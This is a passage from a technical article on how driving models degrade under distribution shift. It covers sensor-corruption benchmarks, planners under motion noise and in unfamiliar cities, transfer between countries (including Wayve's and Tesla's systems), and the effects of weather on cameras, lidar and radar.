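|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between networks that one score accounts for. Scores in artificial fog account for about 12% of the differences between networks in real fog, and scores under the brightness corruption account for about 7% of the differences at night. Frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it tests. The overall correlation of 0.76 also uses raw scores, which are higher for networks that are better in all conditions. Unlike effective robustness, it can be high even if tolerance of artificial corruption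 predicts nothing beyond what general accuracy does. A correlation can help rank networks, but it doesn't show how far any network's performance will fall in real fog.

### Corrupted sensors in driving data

Driving benchmarks apply the same method to camera images and lidar points. In the usual protocol, which *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) follows, a model trains on clean recordings and is then evaluated on corrupted versions of the test recordings without further training. The corruption leaves the streets and the correct bounding boxes unchanged, so these tests come close to pure appearance shifts.

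The scores below are mean average precision out of 100 on nuScenes-C, a corrupted version of nuScenes, as listed in *MambaFusion* (2026). BEVFormer uses only cameras, CenterPoint uses only lidar, and the others use both.

| Condition | BEVFormer | CenterPoint | FUTR3D | BEVFusion | RoboFusion | MambaFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.7 | 59.3 | 64.2 | 68.5 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Random camera noise | 15.0 | – | 55.0 | 64.4 | 66.7 | 74.6 |
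| Random lidar noise | – | 45.8 | 58.9 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 62.5 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 58.4 | 66.1 | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 53.2 | 54.1 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 52.7 | 62.8 | 67.1 | 65.2 |
| Part of lidar view lost | – | 20.8 | 26.3 | 27.2 | 39.5 | 46.0 |

Of the four camera-lidar detectors compared here, those that keep more of their clean score under random lidar noise keep less of it in snow. FUTR3D keeps 92% under the noise but only 82% in snow, while RoboFusion keeps 83% under the noise and 96% in snow. BEVFusion and TransFusion fall between them in both conditions. Four detectors are too few to establish a rule, and TransFusion and RoboFusion are nearly tied in both conditions, but these figures don't support the idea that one ability covers both.

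MambaFusion shows that a model can tolerate noise without filtering it. Random camera noise lowers its score by only 0.3 points, probably because the lidar still works and because training sometimes hid one sensor completely. Random lidar noise lowers the score by 12.4 points, and simulated snow, which affects both sensors, lowers it by 9.7. A good score under camera noise is therefore little evidence that a model will do well in conditions that also degrade the lidar.

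Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) lists two recent detectors at about 70 under random lidar noise, where older ones score 57 to 61, but the older scores are averages over five severity levels and the newer ones use only the second level. MambaFusion's lead in the table also holds only if it followed the same protocol as the older detectors.

Averages also hide how a detector fails as conditions get worse. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) reports results separately for three severities of corruption on MultiCorrupt, another corrupted version of nuScenes. It uses the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines average precision with errors in properties such as position, size and speed. BEVFusion scores 0.70 on clean data.

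| Corruption | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer lidar beams | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Camera fog | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Motion blur | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Sensors misaligned in space | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Sensors misaligned in time | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Fog and misalignment in time do about equal harm on average over the three levels (0.53 and 0.54). The detector still performs well in medium fog but loses 0.25 between medium and dense fog, while its performance falls steadily as misalignment increases. A test in light fog would give a false impression of its performance in dense fog.

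The same paper reports that BEVFusion scores 0.54 with no camera images at all. If the fog test altered only the camera images, as its label implies, then badly fogged images are worse than none. This is as expected for a filter with a fixed weight, which relies on the camera as much in fog as in clear weather. Essl and colleagues trained a version on a mixture of camera-only, lidar-only and combined inputs. It scored 0.70 with lidar alone but still only 0.36 in severe fog, so the car would also need a way to detect when to ignore the camera.

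Severity levels mean different things in different benchmarks. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) sets its three levels of lidar snow by snowfall rate, and the rate at the hardest level is more than 36 times the rate at the easiest. For camera snow it uses levels 1, 3 and 5 of an image-editing library, so the camera and lidar data at a given level may not represent the same storm.

### Noise in the car's motion, and new cities

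*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by exposing the same planners to both noise and unfamiliar places. It uses five planners built for nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator based on recordings from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore. The simulator disturbs the acceleration and steering that the planners command, so the noise is in the car's motion rather than its sensors. The planners receive lists of objects and a map, not images or lidar points. Good results therefore show that a planner can recover from being pushed off course, but not that it can handle sensor noise.

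The disturbance comes in two forms. Independent noise is a new random error at every step. Drifting noise carries much of each error over to the next step, so it pushes the car in the same direction for about half a second, somewhat like a gust of wind.

To test the planners in new places, the researchers converted drone recordings into 1,182 simulated scenarios: 490 from Sindelfingen, 206 from Stuttgart, 205 from Munich, 101 from Berlin and 180 from San Francisco. None of the planners trained on these scenarios, which contain far more pedestrians and cyclists than the usual nuPlan test.

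The planners PlanTF, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner learned by imitation, and PLUTO adds a layer of hand-written rules. PDM-Closed consists entirely of rules. CaRL learned by reinforcement learning. It drove in simulation, and training reinforced actions that earned reward for progress, safety and comfort. Scores run from 0 to 100. The other road users repeat their recorded movements.

| Planner | Familiar cities | Weak independent noise | Strong independent noise | Strong drifting noise | New cities, no noise |
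|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 90.9 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 48.1 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 83.0 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 90.4 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 87.2 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 37.5 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 93.3 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 72.6 |

Tolerance of weak noise did not carry over to new cities. Weak independent noise lowered no planner's score by more than about 3%, while the new cities lowered CaRL's score by 23% and the others' by 48% to 60%. PlanTF kept more of its score under weak noise than PLUTO or PDM-Closed did, but lost 60% of it in the new cities.

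The planners differ more clearly under strong noise. CaRL and PDM-Closed come first and second both under strong noise and in the new cities. The three imitation planners follow, but their order in the new cities depends on whether each scenario or each city counts equally. Sindelfingen supplies 41% of the scenarios, and PLUTO scored 11.9 there, against 49.2 for Diffusion Planner. If each city counts equally, PLUTO averages 47 and Diffusion Planner 33.

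Drifting noise did more damage than independent noise to every planner, even though the drifting error was only about half as large at a typical moment with the settings used. Only independent errors partly cancel, which is also why a constant offset does more damage than sensor noise.

CaRL's lead comes mostly from progress. It covered 83% of the recorded driver's distance, against 39% for PLUTO and 50% for PDM-Closed, but all three caused collisions in about 11% of scenarios. The lead narrowed when the simulated cars could react to the planner. PLUTO's score in the new cities rose to 63.0 and CaRL's slipped to 70.3, and CaRL then caused more collisions than PLUTO (about 16% against 11%). CaRL's training reward also resembles the benchmark's score. This can't fully explain the lead, since PDM-Closed optimizes for similar goals and still lost half its score, but the experiment included only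 one reinforcement-learning planner, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the method.

The scoring also differs between the two sets of scenarios. Canevaro and colleagues loosened several limits for the new cities because the original limits cut the recorded drivers' score from about 90 to 65. For example, they allowed the car 3 m outside the drivable area instead of 0.3 m. The looser limits favour the planners, so their drops in score in the new cities would probably be larger under the original rules.

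Strong drifting noise lowered Diffusion Planner's score by 37 points in familiar cities but by only 7.5 in the new ones, where it also removed a smaller share of the score. The paper describes noise as compounding the problem of new cities, but these results suggest a milder effect. Noise can lower the score less in scenes where the planner is already failing.

### A planner trained to recover

CaRL's results leave open whether resistance to noise itself helps in new places, or whether something else in its training produced both the resistance and the success there. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team at Mercedes-Benz, offers some evidence. The paper describes a small network trained by reinforcement learning, but with a reward that contains no traffic rules and measures only how closely the car follows the recorded driver's position and speed. The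 network still learns from the consequences of its own actions, so it visits the off-course states that ordinary imitation misses.

On the standard nuPlan test, with other cars reacting and no added noise, the same network scored 32.4 after ordinary imitation and 86.5 after the new training. Under strong random errors in acceleration and steering, DriveMLP stayed above 82, while Diffusion Planner fell to nearly 40. Diffusion Planner had trained partly on artificially displaced starting positions, so some practice at recovery was not enough to prevent the drop. However, the noise test compares two different networks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

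DriveMLP's lead over Diffusion Planner, more than 40 points under noise, shrinks to between about 2 and 12 points in unfamiliar situations. According to the paper, the nuPlan training data contain no scenes of the type "starting left turn". On these, DriveMLP scored 88.6 and Diffusion Planner 86.7 with replayed traffic, and 74.1 and 72.5 with reacting traffic. On InterPlan, a set of rare and difficult interactions, DriveMLP led Diffusion Planner by 12 points on the official 80 scenarios and by about 6 on a larger set of 335. But a version of PLUTO without its rules, trained by ordinary imitation, beat DriveMLP by 12 points on the first set and tied with it on the second. The paper has no test in new cities, so it can't show whether DriveMLP would match CaRL there.

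### Falling snow

Falling snow is difficult because it is both sensor noise and a change in conditions. A detector should ignore the random laser returns from individual flakes, but the snowfall as a whole is evidence that the road may be slippery, the lane markings hidden and other drivers slower.

Corruption benchmarks change the sensor data but keep the streets and traffic of the original recording. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes a typical method, which alters the camera images, deletes some lidar points at random, shifts others slightly and adds false ones. MambaFusion's score of 65.2 in snow therefore measures how well it detects the same cars through snowflakes. The 0.87 correlation between artificial and real snow has a similar limit, because it comes from labelling pixels, and snowfall leaves most of the correct labels unchanged.

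The right answer for a planner can change a lot with the weather. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 m to brake to a stop on a dry road and about 49 m on packed snow, assuming typical friction coefficients of 0.7 and 0.2 and ignoring reaction time. If a detector removes the snowflakes perfectly and passes on only a list of objects, the planner receives the same list on both roads, although the safe following distance differs. The filtering has then turned the snowfall into a concept shift, like the differing rules on red lights. The planner therefore needs the weather or the grip as a separate input.

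An end-to-end policy has the snowflakes directly in its input, so it could learn to slow down for them if its training recordings include real driving in snow. Adding artificial snow to recordings from clear days trains it not to slow down, because the target in each example is still the path and speed a driver chose on a dry road.

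## Driving in a new city or country

Snow can change the correct action on a familiar road. In another city or country, the roads, vehicles, traffic rules and habits of other drivers also change. These changes are different kinds of distribution shift.

| What changes | Example | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sizes | Longer cars in the United States than in Germany | Label shift |
| Look of signs | A speed limit in a red circle in Belgium, in a white rectangle in the United States | Covariate shift |
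| Side of the road | Right in Boston, left in Singapore | Covariate shift if the image shows the side, concept shift if it does not |
| Road layout | Four-way stops, short motorway on-ramps | Covariate shift |
| Traffic rules | Turning right at a red light | Concept shift |
| Manners | How small a gap drivers accept at a junction | Concept shift for a motion predictor |

Only the look of the signs is an appearance shift. The other changes are structural.

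Most street images contain oncoming cars, parked cars or arrows that show which side of the road traffic uses, and a model trained on both sides could learn to read these cues. But an empty lane without markings can look the same in a country that drives on the left and one that drives on the right, even though the correct position differs. Local driving manners mainly affect models that predict how other road users will move. A car may creep towards a junction in the same way for five seconds in two cities, but then drivers in one city usually wait and drivers in the other usually pull out.

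Label shift is often the easiest to correct, since a few averages may describe it. Adapting to new signs and layouts requires recordings from the new place or similar places. Adapting to a changed rule, such as one about red lights, also requires an input that identifies the place.

### Cars of a different size

Around 2020, the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a truck about 5 m long, while Germany's was a compact car of about 4 m. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang and colleagues measured how much such differences reduced the accuracy of the lidar detectors of the time. They trained one detector, PointRCNN, on each of five datasets and tested it on the others. Among the five, KITTI contains clear daytime driving around Karlsruhe, while Waymo covers Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco and includes rain and night.

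On the easiest test, with fully visible cars within 30 m, the KITTI-trained detector reached an average precision of 11.9 out of 100 on Waymo data, while a Waymo-trained detector reached 85.3. The gap was similar on KITTI data, where the Waymo-trained detector reached 13.1 and the KITTI-trained detector reached 82.5.

The detectors still found most of the cars. A detection counted only if the volume shared by the predicted and labelled boxes was at least 70% of the volume they covered together. When Wang and colleagues lowered that threshold to 40% on KITTI, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as one trained on KITTI. The boxes were in roughly the right places but had the wrong dimensions.

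Small errors in size add up quickly under this criterion. If a predicted box has the right centre and direction but is 12% too small in length, width and height, it lies inside the true box and the overlap is 0.88³, or 0.68, so the detection fails. When the boxes are compared from above, only length and width count, so the overlap is 0.88², or 0.77, and the same detection passes. The KITTI-trained detector's score of 45.2 on Waymo data when boxes were compared from above is consistent with this.

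Wang and colleagues then tried several repairs. The scores below are for the same easy test.

| Repair | KITTI to Waymo | Waymo to KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Add the average size difference to every predicted box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Retrain on recordings with resized cars | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Retrain on ten labelled scenes from the new place | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Give each detected car its true size | 77.1 | 78.2 |
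| Train on the new place's data from the start | 85.3 | 82.5 |

Adding the average difference over-corrects, for the reason shown in the hidden-car example. It still raised the score given above for the move to Waymo to 86.1, close to the Waymo-trained detector's 90.1, so most of the remaining error must have been vertical.

The resizing method changes the training data instead. For every labelled car in the German recordings, it enlarges the box by the difference between the two average sizes, stretches the lidar points inside to fit, and pastes them back into the scene. The detector then trains further on these altered scenes. This raised the score by 41.4 points, more than half of the gap, without training on any labelled scenes from the new place. The method does need the average car size there, which Wang and colleagues took from the Waymo labels for their main results. They suggest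 vehicle registries or sales figures as a practical source.

The datasets also differ in their lidars, so the experiment changed more than the country. KITTI's car carried one 64-beam lidar, Waymo's carried five lidars, and the nuScenes car carried one 32-beam lidar. A car in the Waymo data has about ten times as many lidar points on it as a car in nuScenes. Comparing 11.9 with 85.3 controls for the difficulty of the Waymo recordings, because both detectors were tested on them, but not for the difference between the lidars used in training and testing.

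Factors other than the country clearly matter. Lyft's recordings come from Palo Alto, next to Mountain View, yet a Lyft-trained detector scored 64.7 on Waymo data, 20.6 points below the Waymo-trained one. Better sensors in the new location can also hide a drop in performance. A detector trained on the sparse nuScenes data scored 73.4 in bird's-eye view on its own dataset and 78.8 on Waymo's.

The resizing method left the lidar pattern largely alone, so the 41.4 points it recovered are good evidence that average car size was a major cause. The other 32 points are harder to explain. Supplying true sizes recovers most of them, but a detector may misjudge a car's size because an unfamiliar lidar spaces the points differently, and supplying true sizes would correct that error too. PointRCNN is also an old detector, and newer ones, such as the shape-based detector described earlier, perform better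 after the move from Waymo to KITTI.

### How other drivers move

A new place can also make other drivers harder to predict. For the driving part of *Shifts*, Malinin and colleagues trained motion predictors on recordings from Moscow without rain, sleet or snow, then tested them on recordings in any weather from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, where traffic drives on the right, as in Moscow. The network's input is a map with the tracked positions of road users, drawn from above on a grid of one-metre cells. Unfamiliar buildings or light therefore cannot confuse the predictor directly, but they can mislead the detectors that supply the positions.

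The average error over the five-second forecast, scored on the best of up to five predicted paths, rose by 31%, from 0.829 m in dry weather in Moscow to 1.084 m in the two new cities. The error at the end of the forecast rose by 40%, from 1.73 m to 2.42 m. A second type of network had smaller errors, but its average error still rose by 24%.

Combining five copies of the first network reduced its average error to 0.777 m in Moscow and 1.014 m in the new cities. The extra error from the move shrank only from 25.5 cm to 23.7 cm. Combining the copies should have cancelled more of it if each had made its own accidental mistakes in the new cities, so they seem to share most of this error, just as all the well-trained hidden-car detectors share a 0.8 m shortfall.

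Distance from the training conditions seems to matter too. On another test set, with scenes from Skolkovo (just outside Moscow), Innopolis (also in Russia) and Modiin in Israel, the first network's error rose by only 17%. About three quarters of those scenes are Russian.

These tests change place and weather together. About 11% of scenes in the full evaluation collection have rain, sleet or snow. If Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor had the same share, and their dry scenes were as easy as Moscow's, the error in their wet scenes would have to be nearly four times the Moscow figure to explain the whole increase. Place is therefore probably the larger cause, though this would be less certain if the Ann Arbor sample were much wetter or snowier.

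### From Boston to Singapore

An end-to-end policy can lose much more accuracy. Naeinian and colleagues trained a camera-based planner called LAW on the Boston part of nuScenes and tested it in Singapore, then did the reverse. Each version learned from only about two hours of driving. With a standard image network called Swin as the backbone, the Boston-trained planner's average displacement error over three seconds rose from 0.60 m in Boston to 5.86 m in Singapore, a factor of 9.77. The Singapore-trained planner's error rose from 0.87 m in Singapore to 1.11 m in Boston, a factor of 1.28.

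The collision rate rose from 0.32% to 6.19% when testing moved to Singapore. The results table lists this as a factor of 19.34, while the abstract lists 19.43.

Naeinian and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the side of the road, since people drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. This explanation is incomplete, because the side changes whichever city the model moves to. The size of the error also suggests that more went wrong, since a lane is about 3.5 m wide and a planner that kept the right speed but drifted into the next lane would be off by at most that much. Mirroring the Boston recordings left to right would test the explanation more directly, since it would change the side and leave most else unchanged.

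They also replaced Swin, which first learned from labelled photographs, with self-supervised backbones, which learn from unlabelled images, for example by predicting a hidden part from the rest. The table gives displacement errors in metres for some of these backbones. A "fine-tuned" backbone trains along with the planner, while a "fixed" one does not change.

| Backbone and its first training | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Ratio | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston | Ratio |
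|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, labelled photographs | 0.60 | 5.86 | 9.77 | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| I-JEPA, photographs, fixed | 0.60 | 5.87 | 9.78 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| I-JEPA, photographs, fine-tuned | 0.59 | 3.61 | 6.12 | 0.73 | 5.60 | 7.67 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, wide images, fixed | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 1.40 |
| DINOv2, photographs, fine-tuned | 2.38 | 3.50 | 1.47 | 3.69 | 3.80 | 1.03 |

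The main result is in the fourth row, where training the backbone on driving images cuts the ratio from 9.77 to 1.20. This result calls for caution because every result in the table comes from a single training run, and some of the differences look like the instability that different random seeds can produce. Fine-tuning the photograph-trained I-JEPA backbone raises the error of models trained in Singapore and tested in Boston from 0.78 m to 5.60 m, although the errors within Singapore are almost equal. It also makes the move to Boston harder than the move to Singapore, which reverses the asymmetry.

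The fourth row is even odder. The planner trained in Boston has an error of 0.95 m in Singapore, while the same design trained in Singapore has an error of 2.50 m there. The planner trained in Singapore should do better there, so training on the Singapore data most likely went badly for this design. With square images instead of wide ones, the fixed backbone's ratio from Boston to Singapore was 6.64, so the low figure depends heavily on image shape.

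A planner can also have a low ratio because its error in Boston was high. DINOv2's ratio is 1.47, compared with Swin's 9.77, but its Boston error was 2.38 m. A planner that ignored its cameras in both cities could have a ratio close to 1. The errors in metres are the safer guide, and DINOv2's 3.50 m in Singapore is nearly four times the best figure.

It is unclear whether the transfer is truly "zero-shot", because Naeinian and colleagues trained the driving-specific backbones on nuScenes sequences and do not say that they left out the test city. If they included the Singapore images, the backbone had already learned from the "unseen" city, though without any examples of how to drive in it. The result would still be useful, because collecting unlabelled images in a new city costs much less than collecting a full training set. But it would be weaker evidence of generalization than success in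 a city absent from all the training data.

They repeated the experiment on NAVSIM, training a planner called TransFuser on one city at a time and averaging its score over the other three. With a standard backbone, the Boston-trained planner scored highest, with a PDMS of 56.8, and the Singapore-trained one scored lowest, with 48.9. Singapore also had the least training data, about 6 hours, so its low score may come from driving on the left, from having less data, or from both. The amount of data alone did not determine the ranking, since the planner trained on 73 hours from Las Vegas did worse in unfamiliar cities than the one trained on 12 hours from Boston. Each average covers a different set of three cities, so part of any difference may come from how hard those cities are.

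Self-supervised backbones brought gains of up to about 4% on this test, far smaller than on nuScenes. The gains were most consistent in a version of the planner without lidar. Here too, some of the backbones had trained on nuScenes, whose two cities are among the four in NAVSIM.

When training covered all four cities, the choice of backbone mattered much less. Naeinian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of traffic in the data. That variety did not fully prepare planners for other cities, though. Most of the planners that the previous section described in German cities and San Francisco had trained on these same four cities, and all of them lost much of their score.

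### One model for many countries

Wayve, a London company that develops end-to-end driving software for carmakers, uses much more varied training data. It trains a single large model on recordings from many countries and vehicles, without detailed maps, and argues that such a model needs only a little local data to drive somewhere new.

Wayve's main evidence comes from its move from Britain to the United States, which began in October 2024. The model had to switch to the right-hand side and learn four-way stops, right turns on red and merging from short on-ramps. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the model did worse before any US training, then improved fivefold after 100 hours of US recordings and 40-fold after a further 400. The 500 hours took eight weeks to collect. The magazine describes the result as parity with the UK, but *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable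 AI driving* (James, 2025) describes the model as only "approaching" the UK level.

These figures suggest that Wayve's model adapted quickly after a large initial loss in performance. If the 40-fold gain is measured from the first US test and brought the model close to its UK level, the model started at about a fortieth of that level. On this measure, it seems to have faced a shift at least as severe as the one between Boston and Singapore, and to have recovered with a modest amount of local data.

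Wayve next tested a model trained on British and American recordings in Germany. With no German training, it performed three times as well as the first model had in the United States, which the company credits to more diverse data. But Germany and the United States both drive on the right, and the model had already trained on 500 hours of driving on that side. The improvement may come from the variety of the data or from practice with driving on the right. Testing the model in a left-driving country other than Britain, with and without the US data in training, would help show which.

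James also reports that training on recordings from Britain, the United States and Germany together gave better performance in every region than training on local data alone. This is compatible with the hidden-car calculation as long as the model can tell which country it is in. A large model with camera images usually can, at least from the signs and the side of the road traffic drives on, so it can learn separate habits for each country and use the same habits for everything else.

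Japan drives on the left, which should make driving there easier for a model from Britain. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reports that the model completed its first drives there on the first day, and that a month of local data doubled its score on an internal measure. Wayve also reports an eightfold gain from 100 hours of recordings after a change of vehicle, which altered the sensors and handling but not the country.

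Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes the widest test, in which one model drove in 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia over 90 days, with a safety driver on board and no retraining for any region. The test covered more than 10,000 hours, half of them in dense urban areas. Wayve's test fleet had not driven before in 62% of the cities, but most of these were not new to the model, because carmakers or other partners had supplied some recordings from 47% of the 90 cities. Only 14%, or about 13 cities, had no recordings.

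A city with no training data of its own may still resemble places in the training data. Wayve's fleets collect recordings in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo. Slides by Wayve list Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan as cities with no data. Minato is probably the ward in central Tokyo, in which case the model had already learned from streets in the same city, with the same rules and drivers.

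By early 2026 the company was claiming zero-shot driving in more than 500 cities. Its release, carried by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, defines this as driving "without city-specific fine-tuning before deployment", which is a looser standard than having no training data from the city. According to the release, the training data span more than 70 countries, so many of the 500 cities may lie well inside the training distribution. Driving without city-specific fine-tuning may be all that matters to a carmaker that wants to sell one system everywhere, but only the cities without training data show how a model behaves outside its training distribution.

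The published measures don't settle that question. The company reports a 40-fold gain without naming the metric, which could be the distance between takeovers by the safety driver or something else. Routes, traffic and safety drivers may also have differed between countries, and a cautious driver who takes over early lowers the score of the same software. The account of the 90-city tour gives hours and places but no takeover rate. It would be more useful to compare takeovers per 1,000 km in the 13 or so cities without data and in cities with plenty, on routes of similar difficulty. The tour does show that one model can complete supervised drives in many places, which LAW's results with two hours of training gave no reason to expect.

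### Tesla's system on European roads

Tesla's supervised driving system gives outsiders more chance to check a model abroad, because customers and campaign groups can use it. The system, sold as FSD Supervised, steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 after testing it for more than a year and a half on a track and on public roads. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* adds that the authority assessed data from cars driven in Europe as well as data it collected itself. Several other countries followed, and according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), EU member states may vote on wider approval on 15 December. (ETSC is the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group. Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving.)

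*Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a test in which the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be drove about 400 km with the system over three days in July. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h road segments tested around Brussels and averaged 44 km/h there. Its screen often showed a limit of 50 km/h even when the car had also recognised the 30 km/h sign. The car tried to overtake cyclists on streets where the law forbids it, but it was cautious around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them early.

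These errors resemble a structural shift more than an appearance shift. The camera detected the sign, but the car still applied the wrong limit. The system may have given more weight to stored map data, or to the usual limit on such roads, than to the sign, much as the hidden-car detector gives more weight to the average car than to its reading. The overtaking is a different case. A sign in the input distinguishes Belgian cycle streets from ordinary streets, but a model trained on few examples of them has had little chance to learn what the sign requires.

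A setting may explain some of the speeding. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that until November the system could exceed the limit in Europe by up to 50%. In a 30 km/h zone that allows 45 km/h, just above the 44 km/h average that Johanna.be measured. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) objects to this as a design decision, which is separate from what the model learned. The measured average is equally consistent with a car using an incorrect limit of 50 km/h.

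RDW has since approved a cap of 10% above the speed limit, which makes the two explanations easy to separate. On the same streets, a car using the correct limit of 30 km/h should now drive no faster than 33 km/h, while one using a limit of 50 km/h could still drive at 44 km/h. The wrong limit on the screen is already evidence of an error, because a permitted margin would not change the displayed limit.

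The Belgian test has other limits as evidence about distribution shift. It has no matching drives in the United States, so it cannot show how much worse the system does in Belgium. It is also not a zero-shot test, since Tesla had been driving in Europe for some time before the approval. The group campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, and it chose streets where the rules that concern it apply. The test is therefore good for finding a specific weakness but gives a poor estimate of the overall error rate.

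Tesla's own comparison, by contrast, is broad but indirect. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* summarises a Reuters investigation of it. Tesla compared cars that its professional engineers drove with the system switched on against ordinary owners' cars. The engineers covered at most hundreds of thousands of miles and the owners hundreds of millions. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that this gap rules out a comparison of crash rates. Tesla used stand-ins such as hard braking, horn use and indicator use, some of which the researchers considered poor signs of danger. Tesla states in the fine print that the results are not causal estimates. Professional drivers may also brake and signal differently from owners regardless of the software.

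Regulators who rode in the cars had mixed impressions, according to emails that Reuters obtained and that DonanımHaber's *Tesla’nın FSD planı Avrupa’da güvenlik endişelerine takıldı* describes. A Danish official thought the cars coped well with dense traffic in Copenhagen, and a Dutch one was impressed by how they drove around the Arc de Triomphe in Paris, where the layout and driving manners are unusual. These few unsystematic rides suggest that the system can handle some European traffic. A Swedish official was surprised that the system could exceed speed limits. A Finnish official asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads with a limit of 80 km/h, and Nordic regulators asked how the cars would react to elk and other large animals on the road.

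## Rain, snow, fog, darkness and season

Weather can change a driving model's conditions even in its home city, starting with what the sensors record. A street that the car drove all summer looks different on a wet December evening, and the right way to drive along it may differ too.

### What reaches the sensors

Fog consists of water droplets roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, which scatter light out of its path. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast. Contrast falls exponentially with distance, so when visibility is 100 m, a car 50 m ahead appears to a camera with √0.05, or about 22%, of its normal contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the echo from that car has only 5% of its clear-air strength. The droplets also send part of the pulse straight back, and this early echo can be stronger than the one from the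 car.

Automotive radar uses radio waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog hardly weakens them. Radar also measures speed directly. But it gives a much coarser picture than a camera or lidar, and may fail to distinguish a pedestrian from a parked car next to them.

Raindrops are larger and far fewer than fog droplets, and scatter less light. Much of the trouble in rain comes from wet surfaces. A wet road reflects most of a lidar pulse that strikes it at a shallow angle forward, away from the sensor, which leaves holes in the measured road surface. Some pulses bounce off the road, hit another car and return by the same path, so a false copy of that car appears below the road in the lidar data. Cameras also record headlights reflected in the road. Drops on a lens blur part of the image, and spray from a lorry hides the traffic ahead. Heavy rain also weakens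 radar somewhat, because large drops are close in size to the radar's wavelength.

Falling snow returns false echoes to lidar, hides objects behind the flakes and weakens the signal that gets past, according to Yang and Bos (2026) in *Beyond the Snowflakes*. Snow on the ground removes much of the contrast that cameras rely on. Snow or ice that sticks to a sensor's cover can block the sensor until the cover is cleared.

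At night a camera collects fewer photons (particles of light). Photons arrive at random, so their number typically varies by its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day varies by 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 at night varies by 10, or 10%. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. In a thirtieth of a second, a car at 50 km/h travels almost half a metre. Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so darkness barely affects them.

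Seasons also bring changes, such as a low sun shining into the camera at rush hour, bare trees, and leaves on the lane markings. A fleet that records only from April to September collects little data on these conditions.

Grain in night images is the closest of these effects to sensor noise as defined earlier, whereas a blocked lens or fog can persist from frame to frame.

### What changes on the road

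Weather also changes the street itself and the way people use it.

| Condition | How the scene looks | Road and traffic | Correct driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Reflections, blurred patches | Puddles, floods, spray | Longer gaps, a route around deep water |
| Snow | White ground, false echoes | Hidden markings, snowbanks, cars in each other's tracks | Earlier and gentler braking |
| Fog | Low contrast, missing echoes | Slower and more hesitant traffic | A speed that allows stopping within the visible distance |
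| Darkness | Dim and grainy, with glare | Pedestrians in dark clothes, less traffic | Lower speed on unlit roads |
| Autumn and winter | Low sun, bare trees | Wet leaves, ice in the shade | Caution on shaded bends |

The first column of effects lists appearance shifts, and the second lists structural shifts. The effects in the third column are concept shifts when the model's input doesn't show what changed, such as when the cameras can't see ice.

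In fog, a detector might find every car within sensor range, and a planner that learned its speed from clear days could still drive too fast to stop for whatever lies beyond. Suppose the sensors reach 50 m and the car needs one second to react. With the friction coefficients from the earlier braking example, it can stop within 50 m from about 73 km/h on dry road (0.7) but only from about 44 km/h on packed snow (0.2).

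A driving model can fail in bad weather in three separate ways. A detector may miss a car because the car looks unfamiliar. A motion predictor given perfect positions may still predict that cars will keep to painted lanes, when real drivers follow the wheel tracks in the snow. A planner given perfect positions and predictions may still brake as late as it would on a dry road. Good performance at detection, prediction or planning is weak evidence of good performance at the other two. Most weather benchmarks test only perception, because they score models against labelled pixels or boxes.

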